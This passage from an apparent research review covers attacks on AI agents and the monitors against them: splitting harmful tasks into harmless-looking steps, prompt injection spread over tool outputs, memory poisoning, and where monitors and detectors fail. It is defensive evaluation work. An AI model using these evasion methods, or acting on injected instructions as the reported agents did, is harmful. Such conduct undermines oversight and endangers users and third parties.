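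The baseline is low partly because one criterion for selecting the questions was that Qwen2.5-7B failed them, and a low baseline leaves more room for uplift. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with four stronger downloadable models, the value of GPT-5's help varied widely.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |
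| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |

Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 scored low on their own partly because they refused some questions. An attacker could remove those refusals with modest extra training, so their measured uplift is probably too high. The zero uplift measured for Qwen3-235B may be too low, because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key and the selection may have favoured it. Uplift depends as much on what the attacker already has as on the strong model's safeguards. As downloadable models improve, a strong model will add less on these 50 questions.

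Brown and colleagues also ran a control that DecompBench lacks. They split questions from WMDP, the older set that models answer willingly, and found that accuracy was lower than when they asked the questions directly. But on BSD, accuracy rose as the attacker divided each question into more parts. If splitting helped only because it gave the strong model more chances to think, it should have helped on WMDP too. They conclude that the gain on BSD came from the strong model's answers, which the attacker couldn't get by asking directly.

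Splitting probably lowers performance on WMDP because a weak model has to put the pieces together and some information gets lost, whereas a strong model answering the whole question can use everything it knows. The attacker then accepts worse answers to avoid a refusal. For DecompBench's agents, a list of steps seems to help in itself, perhaps because carrying out a long plan is harder for them than following one instruction at a time. The control on questions therefore can't show how much of DecompBench's rise in success comes from avoiding refusals.

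Splitting helped less where refusals were already rare. Another attack did better than splitting on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about as well on the two Claude models. Brown and colleagues count Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models on which their method did best, although another attack scored 0.7 points higher, a negligible difference. Splitting clearly did better than the other attacks on GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 resisted every other attack fairly well, but it answered almost half of the smaller questions.

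### Existing tasks spread over several requests

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, found a much smaller drop in refusals. They took 365 harmful single-request tasks, some from earlier research and others they had adapted from harmless tasks, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to split each into several requests. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, averages 3.19 requests per task, and the agent receives all of a task's requests in one conversation.

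Across six agents, refusals fell by between 6.0 and 28.1 percentage points, and the success rate rose by between 8.8 and 27.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest change on both measures, with its success rate rising from 45% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest, but it already completed about 80% of the single requests, which left little room for an increase. It completed 89% of the tasks when they were spread out, so its small change isn't a sign of safety.

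GPT-4.1 judged these outcomes by reading each trace. Li and colleagues had human reviewers check 309 traces that it had marked as completed, and the reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgments. They agreed slightly less often for spread-out tasks (92%) than for single requests (95%), so GPT-4.1 may have exaggerated the increase by two or three percentage points. The check doesn't show how many completed tasks GPT-4.1 missed.

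Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, which allows a comparison on the same models.

| Agent | MT-AgentRisk: refusals, one request | MT-AgentRisk: refusals, several requests | DecompBench: refusals, whole | DecompBench: refusals, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% | 24.4% | 88.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 19.5% | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% | 7.4% | 23.8% | 1.8% |

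Refusal rates fell less on MT-AgentRisk than on DecompBench partly because they started lower. The two more cautious agents refused only about half of MT-AgentRisk's single requests, so their refusal rates couldn't fall by 80 points as they did on DecompBench. But the proportional drop was also smaller. After the tasks were split, their refusal rates on MT-AgentRisk were still between a third and a half of the original level, compared with 6% to 8% on DecompBench.

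Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the individual requests in MT-AgentRisk are less harmless than the steps in DecompBench. This is plausible, since MT-AgentRisk's original tasks were not written to be divided. Li and colleagues classify only 30.4% of the rewritten tasks as decompositions, where the harm emerges when the parts are combined. The rest leave the harmful task intact and make the agent reach it indirectly. This mix may explain less than it seems to, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69% of the decompositions and 73% of the others, a difference within the margin of error.

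Another likely cause is whether the agent can see the earlier conversation. In MT-AgentRisk, an agent that receives the third request can still read the first two, so it may notice that the requests are harmful together. DecompBench clears the earlier conversation. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of clearing the conversation. That requires running the same tasks with and without the earlier conversation.

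Li and colleagues had a model divide 70 of the tasks into five to ten requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose with the number of requests. Kothamasu and colleagues saw no consistent trend between the number of steps and success in DecompBench, but its longer lists belong to different tasks from its shorter ones, and only one task has three steps and only one has nine. The effect of splitting doesn't seem to come from doing it automatically. When four experts in attacking AI systems divided 100 tasks by hand, without having seen MT-AgentRisk, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 39% to 93%.

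Refusal rates can also rise again without retraining. In ToolShield, a method from Li and colleagues, an agent tries out a new tool in a simulation, writes notes on how its use could cause harm, and keeps the notes in its context during later work. With these notes, refusals of the spread-out tasks rose by between 17.0 points for GPT-5.2 and 57.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks. The agents could therefore recognise much of the harm in tasks they had previously carried out. They could see the whole conversation, though, and would have much less to check against the notes if an attacker put each request in a fresh session.

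Splitting a task usually changes its wording, which can itself affect how much help a model gives. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares benignly worded, split-up requests with openly malicious ones and rates how actionable the replies are. The benign version scored 0.86 points higher on average across models. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 2.03 on the benign version and 1.25 on the malicious one. This is independent evidence that models help more when the harmful aim is hidden, but neither this study nor DecompBench nor MT-AgentRisk separates the effect of splitting from that of benign wording.

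### Refusals and external monitors

A refusal rate reflects the agent's own safety training, not the performance of an external monitor, which Pramod and colleagues test separately. In DecompBench, the agent sees little more than a per-step monitor would. A company's monitor could see all the steps, so a low refusal rate wouldn't show whether that monitor would catch the harmful plan.

Published refusal figures can also mix a guard's blocks with refusals by the safety-trained model behind it. If a company's system includes both, a user who gets no help may not know which was responsible. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) therefore counts the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately. Otherwise, researchers could credit a useless guard with refusals that the model would have made anyway.

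Li and colleagues tested two guards and showed that an agent's behaviour reveals little about how well a monitor will work. On 100 tasks from MT-AgentRisk, LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard system, lowered the success rate by only about 3 percentage points. A second guard, which checked the agent's trace against a safety policy at every step, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 88% to 16%. This guard was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the same model that completed most of the tasks as an agent stopped most of them when its job was to look for violations.

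The 100 tasks were unusually favourable to the attacker, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of the full set. More seriously, the comparison includes no false-positive rate for the guard, and a company couldn't use a guard that stopped a large share of ordinary work. DecompBench can't be used to measure that rate because all of its tasks are harmful.

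## Does it help to show the monitor the whole task?

Unlike DecompBench, the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes benign traces, so it can also measure false positives. In the main comparison, a monitor that read one agent message at a time caught 78% of the harmful traces while flagging at most 10% of the benign ones. A monitor that read the whole history caught 96%.

Showing the monitor the history clearly helped. But 78% is puzzling for a per-step monitor, which should miss almost everything if the harm only appears when the steps are combined.

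### Three choices in designing a monitor

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by what it sees, how often it judges, and what it scores. In the office leak, a monitor could see only the agent's message saying it will give the contractor access, or everything since the first request. It could judge after every message or only after the agent's messages. It could score either how malicious the requests look together or how harmful the agent's current action is.

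Three of their monitors matter most here.

| Monitor | What it sees | When it judges | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | The agent's current message | After each agent message | The agent's action in that message |
| Whole-history, intent | Everything so far | After every message, including the user's | The overall intention of the tasks |
| Whole-history, action | Everything so far | After each agent message | The agent's current action |

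The 96% figure is for the intent monitor, which differs from the per-step monitor in all three respects. Comparing the action monitor with the per-step monitor is a fairer test of the effect of history, because both judge at the same points and score the agent's action.

All three are ordinary language models, briefly prompted to rate suspicion from 1 to 10. The researchers usually averaged five ratings per message and used the highest average in a trace as its score, so one very suspicious message is enough to get the whole trace flagged.

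### The decomposition data

The requests come from DecomposedHarm. Chen and colleagues adapted its harmful tasks from an older agent benchmark. The 582 harmful sequences have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven, and the 583 benign ones are ordinary multi-step tasks.

DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of each conversation, so Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 write the rest. The finished traces average about 30 messages for harmful tasks and 28 for benign ones.

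The researchers showed Gemma the user's hidden goal when it wrote the harmful traces. They wanted traces of an agent that interpreted each request correctly, and single requests were often too ambiguous for that. As a result, the agent in the traces sometimes had more information than a real agent would, and it sometimes started on the harmful goal before the user had asked for that step.

They made a second version of the 582 harmful traces by inserting a benign request, with probability one half, into each gap between two harmful requests. A sequence of seven harmful requests has six gaps, so it gained about three benign requests on average. Gemma then rewrote the agent's side from the start.

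### What the history adds

These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, with both versions of the harmful traces combined.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall, with at most 10% false positives | Harmful traces missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 0.904 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole-history, action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Whole-history, intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 4.4% |

Most of the improvement remains in the fairer comparison, where the monitor sees the history but still scores the agent's action. Adding the history cut the share of missed traces from 21.6% to 5.7%. Both figures count a trace as caught if the monitor flagged it at any point, however early. Asking about overall intent instead of the action added little more.

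The researchers chose each threshold on the same benign traces they used to measure false positives, which can make a monitor look better than it is. To check for this, they chose the threshold on a separate tenth of the benign traces and repeated the test with 500 random splits. Recall barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose to almost 11% on average.

The per-step monitor's 78% recall is also less certain than it looks, because a slightly different set of benign traces can leave the monitor with no usable threshold. The researchers redrew the test traces at random 2,000 times, and in 12% of the draws no threshold kept false positives within 10%. This happens because the monitor gives many benign traces its highest score, so even the strictest threshold flags them.

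Ten percent is also generous, since some AI control research allows only 2% of traces to be sent for human review. Pramod and colleagues tested these three monitors on both decomposition and prompt injection. At 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold, so at least one of the two whole-history monitors can't meet that limit on decomposed tasks, despite an AUC above 0.95.

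### Benign requests in between

Mixing in benign requests made little difference. The AUC of every Gemma monitor changed by at most 0.012, and recall fell by one to five percentage points. The published averages imply that recall on the mixed traces alone was about 76% for the per-step monitor, 93% for the action monitor and 94% for the intent monitor.

The per-step monitor lost the most of the three, about 4.5 points. It isn't shown the other requests, so its loss must come from something else, such as chance or differences in what Gemma wrote the second time. The same causes could explain some or all of the whole-history monitors' smaller losses, so the experiment gives little evidence that the benign requests themselves caused those losses.

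It was also a mild test. The harmful requests still outnumbered the benign ones by about two to one. The mixed traces averaged 42 messages, while the benign traces used for comparison still averaged 28, and each extra message gives a monitor another chance to flag the trace. Longer benign traces would have made the test harder.

### Other models as monitors

Pramod and colleagues ran the three monitors on nine models, using the harmful traces without inserted requests. Each cell shows AUC, then recall with at most 10% false positives.

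| Model | Per-step | Whole-history, action | Whole-history, intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.863 / 69% | 0.901 / 78% | 0.941 / 88% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.897 / 73% | 0.942 / 90% | 0.961 / 94% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.897 / 70% | 0.948 / 93% | 0.957 / 97% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.930 / 84% | 0.953 / 95% | 0.963 / 97% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.927 / 83% | 0.964 / 97% | 0.968 / 98% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.909 / 81% | 0.953 / 95% | 0.961 / 98% |
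| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.877 / 35% | 0.943 / 95% | 0.966 / 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.904 / 79% | 0.966 / 94% | 0.968 / 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.935 / 90% | 0.966 / 96% | 0.968 / 97% |

History helped every model, including those that weren't used to write the traces. Even the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, had a higher AUC as an intent monitor, which is shown the history, than any larger model had as a per-step monitor.

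A tenth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shows how recall at a fixed limit can mislead. It was tested only as the two whole-history monitors, on a quarter of the traces, and caught 55% of the harmful ones despite an AUC of about 0.945. Each message had only one Haiku rating, always a whole number. Flagging at 9 put false positives above the 10% limit, while flagging at 10 gave no false positives but missed many harmful traces. The low recall is largely a result of these coarse ratings. Mistral's 35% recall as a per-step monitor may have a similar cause, since its AUC was not far below the others.

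All these runs used the same traces, and Chen and colleagues had already found that monitors with history did better on the same harmful requests. Results from nine models show that the advantage doesn't depend on one particular monitor, but not that it would hold for other harmful tasks.

### When history is not enough

Some monitors that saw earlier messages did no better than the per-step monitor. Two sets of prompts from Chen and colleagues included eight worked examples, followed by all the user's requests and tool outputs so far. On Gemma, monitors using these prompts gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of benign traces, so no threshold kept false alarms within the 10% limit. One had an AUC of only 0.839.

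Guard models had mixed results too. Pramod and colleagues gave them the transcript up to each agent message. On the traces without inserted requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the harmful ones and Qwen3Guard 69%, compared with 81% for Gemma as a per-step monitor. Replacing Llama Guard's usual list of harms with one written for the benchmark raised its recall to almost 90%. None of the guards ran without the history, so we don't know how much it affected these scores, but even with it they scored below the prompted whole-history monitors.

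Showing a monitor too much may also make it less accurate. Arike and colleagues, whose work Pramod and colleagues summarise, found that monitors looking for sabotage often did better with less information. They proposed having one model call pick out suspicious quotations and a second call judge only those. On Gemma, this method matched the action monitor's recall of 93%. On Qwen3.6, its recall was 86%, nine points below the action monitor's, and its AUC was slightly lower than the per-step monitor's. The second call doesn't have to read a long transcript, but it can't judge anything the first call leaves out.

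Showing monitors the history helped more than asking them for longer reasoning. When the researchers told monitors to reason step by step, Gemma produced about 50 to 80 times as much text and its AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 also produced far more text, but its AUC fell slightly. Adding the history raised AUC by about 0.05 on Gemma and 0.04 on Qwen3.6 in the fairer comparison.

### Why the per-step monitor does so well

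In BSD, the biology benchmark by Brown and colleagues, a detector that read one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.904 for the per-step monitor in the Oxford benchmark. Both judged pieces of divided tasks without context, but the tests differ in several ways that favour the Oxford monitor.

The most important difference is that BSD's detector read what the attacker asked, while the Oxford monitor read what the agent did. A harmless request can lead to a harmful action. In the Oxford traces, the agent usually explains what it is about to do before each tool call. Gemma wrote those explanations with access to the hidden goal, so they can reveal a purpose that the user's request left out.

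Many of the agent's actions are also openly harmful. Claude Opus 5 read all 1,164 harmful traces, without being told the goal, and looked for the first action that was harmful in itself, such as entering an account without permission. It found one in 1,059 traces, and in 60% of those, the action came before the agent committed to the final goal. The recall figures cover only these 1,059 traces and leave out the 105 in which Opus 5 found no such action. A per-step monitor can catch some of these actions without context, but it may need the history to detect, for example, that the account belongs to someone else. That would explain why history also helped.

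By contrast, guards flagged only about 3% of DecompBench's steps, which were made to look harmless. But these guards read the instructions given to the agent rather than its actions, so the results being compared differ in two ways.

The two AUC figures also measure different things. BSD's is the chance that a single harmful prompt scores above a single benign one. The Oxford figure compares whole traces by their highest-scoring message. Suppose that every trace has ten messages. In each harmful trace, one message scores above everything in the benign traces, and the other nine are indistinguishable from benign messages. The AUC for single messages is then

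0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

which is close to guessing. But every harmful trace has one message that scores above all the benign ones, so the AUC for whole traces is 1. The same detector would look almost useless on one measure and perfect on the other.

BSD's benign prompts were harder to tell apart from the harmful ones, too. They came from splitting WMDP questions, and BSD itself draws on WMDP, so both groups cover similar subjects. The benign Oxford traces are ordinary tasks, and many may be distinguishable from the harmful ones by subject alone. The detectors also differed, with BSD using Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from 2024. Its age and size probably don't explain the whole gap, since even the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.863 as a per-step monitor on the Oxford traces. However, nobody has run the two detectors on the same data.

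The best way to separate these explanations would be to have one model judge the Oxford users' requests one at a time, which no monitor in the Oxford benchmark does. The closest monitor reads all the user's requests and tool outputs so far, but none of the agent's messages, and had an AUC of 0.945 on Gemma. The requests and outputs together therefore contain most of the evidence, but this result doesn't show how much of it is in a single request.

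Pramod and colleagues tested whether showing Gemma the hidden goal had made detection too easy. They had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful traces without seeing the goal, then ran the intent monitor on both versions. The monitor flagged 42 of the original traces and 40 of the rewritten ones. However, in 34 of those 40, the first flag was on a user message, and the user messages were the same in both versions. The result is reassuring about the intent monitor but provides little evidence about the per-step monitor, which reads only the messages that Gemma rewrote.

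The same experiment suggests that the harmful plans are not very well hidden. The intent monitor had an AUC of 0.885 on the original versions of these traces after only eight messages, when most of the plan is still to come. Eight messages usually cover about two requests and the agent's work on them. Either the early requests reveal a lot, or the harmful and benign tasks differ in some other way that the monitor can detect.

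Harm seems much harder to predict when every early step looks innocent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 traces in which the early steps look ethical when read alone but prepare for an openly unethical action. Language models had to judge from the steps before that action whether the trace would end badly, and they struggled even though they saw all of those steps. Much of the success of whole-history monitors on the Oxford traces may therefore come from openly harmful actions, or from early clues that a more careful attacker would avoid.

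### Reviewers who see the finished code

In software development, the combined result of several harmless-looking requests can be examined directly. MOSAIC-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026 (since revised), has 199 chains of three routine coding tickets, which are short descriptions of changes for a developer to make. Together, the three changes in each chain leave a web application with a security hole.

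An automated test tries to exploit each application while it is running. A chain entered the benchmark only if the attack failed after the first ticket and after the second, but worked after the third. This is stronger evidence that the harm depends on the combination of tickets than a judge's opinion of each ticket would be. The rule doesn't test the third ticket alone, but the builders also rejected chains in which a single ticket obviously contained the whole exploit.

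Nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of the chains, with only two refusals in all the runs. When four of them also received each complete change as a single request, the share of exploitable results fell to between 0% and 20%. The Claude agents mostly refused, while OpenAI's Codex agents mostly wrote a safer version of the code, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

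These success rates are for chains that were selected because they work. About 400 candidates were considered, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that its exploit didn't succeed reliably. Some of the tested models had also helped select the chains, but they produced exploitable code less often than the other models (60% of the time versus 70%), so there is no sign that the selection made the chains especially easy for them.

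The experiment also had a full-context condition, in which the agent worked through the tickets in one session and could see the earlier ones. This closed only about half of the gap between separate tickets and a single request. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an agent produced exploitable code in 70% of chains with separate tickets and 10% with a single request, full context would lower the rate to about 40%.

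Lack of information therefore explains only part of the failure. An agent that has read all three tickets still has to work out what they do together, while a single request describes the complete change and its intended result. The single request is also worded differently, so the remaining half of the gap could be due to the wording as well as the difficulty of connecting the tickets.

Ten language models then reviewed the code changes from all three tickets together, as a colleague would before accepting them. Splitting the work could therefore no longer hide any of the changes. On average, the models approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes, with rates between 10% and 38%. When they also received the surrounding code, the average approval rate fell to about 16%, but three of the ten still approved more than a quarter.

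Changing the reviewers' instructions helped at least as much. The first set of reviewers was told to check quality and correctness like a senior engineer. When a subset of reviewers was instead told to look for a way to attack the application, they approved 3% to 18% of the vulnerable changes. One of them, a small Gemma model, caught 88% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly rejected 28 of 608 real changes from open-source projects, a false-positive rate of 4.6%. The other reviewers have no comparable rate under the new instructions, so some of their improvement may come from rejecting more changes of every kind. The attackers also did not adapt to the new instructions.

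On the Oxford traces, by contrast, asking about the agent's action or the user's intent made almost no difference to most models once they had the history. One likely reason is that the harm there is often obvious, such as an agent entering an account without permission. A security hole made of three ordinary code changes takes expertise and a deliberate search to find, so a reviewer can read all three and still miss it.

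### When the agent has a hidden aim

The UK's AI Security Institute describes AI control tests as a game in which a red team designs models to cause harm and a blue team builds the protections. In SHADE-Arena, a set of these tests from Anthropic, the agent gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. A second model, which doesn't know about the secret task, reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it is. The agent succeeds only if it finishes both tasks and the rating stays below 80 out of 100. Pramod and colleagues report that giving the monitor more history was not enough in the pull-request experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland.

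## What changes when the harmful instruction comes from a tool's output?

When a user splits a harmful task into steps, a monitor catches more if it can read the earlier steps, and it matters little whether it is prompted to rate the user's intent or the agent's action. With prompt injection, this choice matters a great deal. Pramod and colleagues ran the same monitors on traces with injected instructions. Of the monitors that read the whole history, the one that rated the intent of the conversation had an AUC of 0.521, which is close to guessing, while the one that rated the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985. This difference comes mostly from what the harmful and benign traces have in common.

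### How an injection test works

Several of the newer tests build on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It contains 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated tool suites: an office workspace, a bank, travel bookings and the messaging service Slack. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that solves it. The benchmark pairs these tasks with goals that an outsider might plant, and puts instructions to pursue them into data that the agent's tools return.

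In the office example, the user's task would be the mail summary and the planted goal would be the leak. After the run, AgentDojo's software inspects the simulated environment and records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the planted goal. Researchers need both results because an agent that stops work when it notices the suspicious email has resisted the attack but left the employee without a summary.

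These tests are multi-step because the agent makes several tool calls to complete the user's task and sometimes several more for the planted goal, but the planted instruction arrives whole. The attack would resemble decomposition if its text were spread over several tool outputs, none of which contained the full plan. The tool outputs would then take the place of the user's requests.

AgentDojo tests whole instructions. Its software can put the same instruction in several places, but each copy is complete. The Oxford injection data, which comes from AgentDojo runs, also uses whole instructions. So does *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), which studies where in a run the instruction appears. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions spread over several outputs within a run, and Azarafrooz's dataset spreads them over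 separate sessions.

### Why the monitor's question mattered

Pramod and colleagues started from 947 pairs, each combining a user task with a planted goal. For every pair, AgentDojo's published logs contain a run where the planted text reached the agent. They cut each run off at about the point where the agent read that text. The logs contained few successful attacks because most of the recorded agents were strong models that usually refused, so the researchers had Gemma 4 write up to three endings for each pair, which produced 2,828 traces.

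| What the agent does after reading the planted text | Traces | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the planted goal and finishes the user's task | 938 | Harmful |
| Carries out the planted goal and abandons the user's task | 943 | Harmful |
| Refuses the planted goal and finishes the user's task | 947 | Benign |

The benign traces contain the planted text too, so this is very different from a test of whether a monitor can detect an attack in a tool output. A monitor that recognised planted instructions perfectly and gave the highest score to every trace containing them would score all 2,828 traces the same, harmful and benign. Its AUC would be exactly 0.5.

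The intent monitor came close to this. When it ran on Gemma 4, it gave its highest score to 63% of the benign traces, so it had no usable threshold.

| Monitor | AUC on injection | Recall, with at most 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step, action | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Whole-history, intent | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole-history, action | 0.985 | 99.7% |

More history can't help a monitor that reacts to the planted text, because both groups have that text in their history and differ only in what the agent does next. The per-step monitor never receives the planted text, yet it did far better than the intent monitor.

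History still helped a monitor that rated the action, raising its recall from 81.5% to 99.7%, probably because an action such as sending a file to an outside address can be normal or harmful depending on what the user asked for. With the whole history, the action monitor's first flag also fell within the harm window on 95% of the harmful traces. That window usually covers just two messages here, the agent's decision to comply and its first tool call.

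But the two whole-history monitors also differ in timing, because only the intent monitor judges tool outputs as they arrive. Once it scores the planted text 10, a later refusal can't lower the trace's score. Pramod and colleagues made a similar change to one of the prompts from Chen and colleagues and raised its AUC from 0.511 to 0.852, but they again changed the timing along with the question, and they also let the monitor read the agent's messages.

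A separate experiment suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation. The researchers made the agent refuse partway through decomposed tasks. On all but the smallest model, the intent monitor gave the refusal message an average of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. These scores reflected the harm in the request, even though the monitor was judging a message in which the agent declined to do harm.

The intent monitor may still notice injected instructions despite its AUC of 0.521. Every trace in the test contains planted text, so the test can't show how well a monitor separates attacked runs from ordinary ones. A company that wants a record of every attempted attack might find the intent monitor's flags useful. If the flags stop the agent automatically, though, they will often interrupt work after the agent has already resisted the attack.

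The data also makes the action monitor's job fairly easy. The researchers accepted a harmful trace only if the agent's first message about the planted goal named its target, such as the recipient or account, or said that the agent was following the embedded instruction. They had Gemma rewrite 426 traces to meet this rule. A hijacked agent that doesn't announce its next move would be harder to catch. The action monitor also did worse with smaller models. In the Qwen3.5 family, its AUC fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. The intent monitor scored between 0.58 and 0.71 at every size, so its weakness isn't limited to Gemma.

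### Where in the run the instruction appears

The Oxford data includes only runs in which the planted text reached the agent. In practice, an agent may finish its work without opening the email or file that contains the attack. Rashidi measured how much this matters in 20 office scenarios that each call for three tools in order. In each run, he put a complete instruction in the output of one tool, at a position from first to fifth.

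With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the attack success rate was 60% at the first position, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and zero at the fourth and fifth. Most of the later instructions never reached the agent, so this decline doesn't show that it becomes more careful as the run goes on.

| Position | Runs that never reached the text | Reached it and resisted | Followed it | Success rate among runs that reached it |
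|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. Between the first and second positions, the overall success rate fell by two thirds, but among runs that reached the text it fell only from 67% to 57%. Too few runs reached the text at later positions to show whether the agent resists late instructions better. No scenario needs a fourth or fifth tool, so an agent reaches those positions only if it makes extra calls. Rashidi also used the number of tool calls to infer whether an agent had reached the text, which is only approximate when the agent uses the tools out of order.

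Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the instructions at any position. At the first position, it made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs, so only the other 11 tested whether it would follow an instruction. An agent that followed such instructions 20% of the time would have about a 9% chance of following none in 11 runs.

Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool output would be a low-overhead defence, since 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 18 failures occurred there. That share depends on his short tasks, many of which the agent finished after one call. In a longer task, the agent would read more outputs, and cleaning the first would not hinder an attacker who controls a later one.

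### Instructions spread over several outputs

AgentLAB was designed for longer attacks. It has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, some taken from AgentDojo, and covers five kinds of attack. In two of them the user is the attacker. The other three work through material that the agent reads:

- *Task injection* adds a harmful task to the user's own task through a series of tool outputs.
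- *Objective drifting* gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve, for example by making a shopping agent favour a brand over a low price.
- *Memory poisoning* plants false notes that the agent stores and retrieves in later work.

Language models write the planted text and revise it according to how the agent responds. Jiang and colleagues compared task injection with a standard AgentDojo attack that puts the whole instruction in one message. They also tried a small classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, meant to detect malicious instructions in tool outputs. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025.

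| Agent | Success rate, one message | Success rate, several outputs | Several outputs, with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The longer attack did better on five of the six agents, though only barely on Gemini 3 Flash. Spreading the attack across turns can't be assumed to explain the whole gain, because the longer attack also adapts to the agent, while the one-message attack uses a fixed template. In further runs on GPT-4o and Qwen3, Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more attack turns raised the success rate more than allowing more revisions did. But extra turns also give the attacker extra chances, so those runs don't isolate the effect of spreading either.

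The detector, a classifier that looks for malicious instructions, cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. This suggests that the fragments were not very well hidden, because the detector should have found little if each output had looked harmless, as the steps in DecompBench mostly do. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences made for one-message attacks don't carry over reliably to longer ones, but this one worked quite well against task injection. They report no false-positive rate for it, so it may also block many harmless outputs.

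Their conclusion fits memory poisoning better. The detector lowered the attack's success rate only from 67.3% to 55.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 38.8% to 32.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted every task injection, so an agent that resists instructions injected into its current task can still be vulnerable to false notes in its memory. Jiang and colleagues give GPT-5.1's average over all five attacks as 69.9%, but the five rates they list average 60.2%.

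### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In AgentDojo, the user's request is enough to determine what the agent should do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defence can therefore score well by making the agent ignore whatever its tools return. Many real tasks require the agent to use what its tools return. Suppose an employee tells the agent to send a document to the contractor whose address is in the project file. The agent has to take the address from the file, so if an outsider has changed the address, the document goes to the wrong person.

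This kind of attack is hard to detect with a monitor that judges the agent's action. The employee asked the agent to send the document, and the agent sends it. The monitor can detect the attack only by noticing that the address is wrong, and the trace may contain nothing to compare the address with.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, from five kinds of task in which the next action depends on earlier tool output. The agent may have to:

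- use a tool that the user has named for the next step, although the output it has just read calls for another;
- copy a value, such as an account number, from one output into the next call;
- choose between two actions according to a condition;
- calculate something, such as the lowest price, before acting;
- follow instructions in a document because the user told it to.

Each kind has a matching attack. Of eight defences tested on agents that used GPT-4o-mini, two, Progent and Melon, cut the attack success rate to near zero when the attack called for an unauthorised tool or abused the user's permission to follow a document. Neither did much better than no defence when the attack altered a value, a condition or a calculation. Both check whether a tool call is allowed, and in these attacks the call is allowed but its content is wrong.

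Progent also blocked legitimate work, so the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks even without an attack. Task Shield, a defence that uses another language model to check actions against the user's goal, roughly tripled the running time. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not support tasks of this kind.

AgentPI used only one small model from 2024, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the difficulty it exposes doesn't depend on the model. None of the eight defences is a monitor like the Oxford action monitor, but that monitor would face the same problem whenever the agent performs the requested action with a false value. The monitor's AUC of 0.985 comes from AgentDojo tasks, where the planted goal is an action the user never asked for.

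### Do detector scores carry over to new data?

A small classifier trained to recognise planted instructions can screen each tool output before the agent reads it, and it costs less to run than prompting a general language model. Such detectors often have excellent published scores, but these may come from test data that resembles their training data.

Fomin (2026) measured the effect of this resemblance in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, including injected instructions, other attacks and harmless requests. He trained simple classifiers on language models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads.

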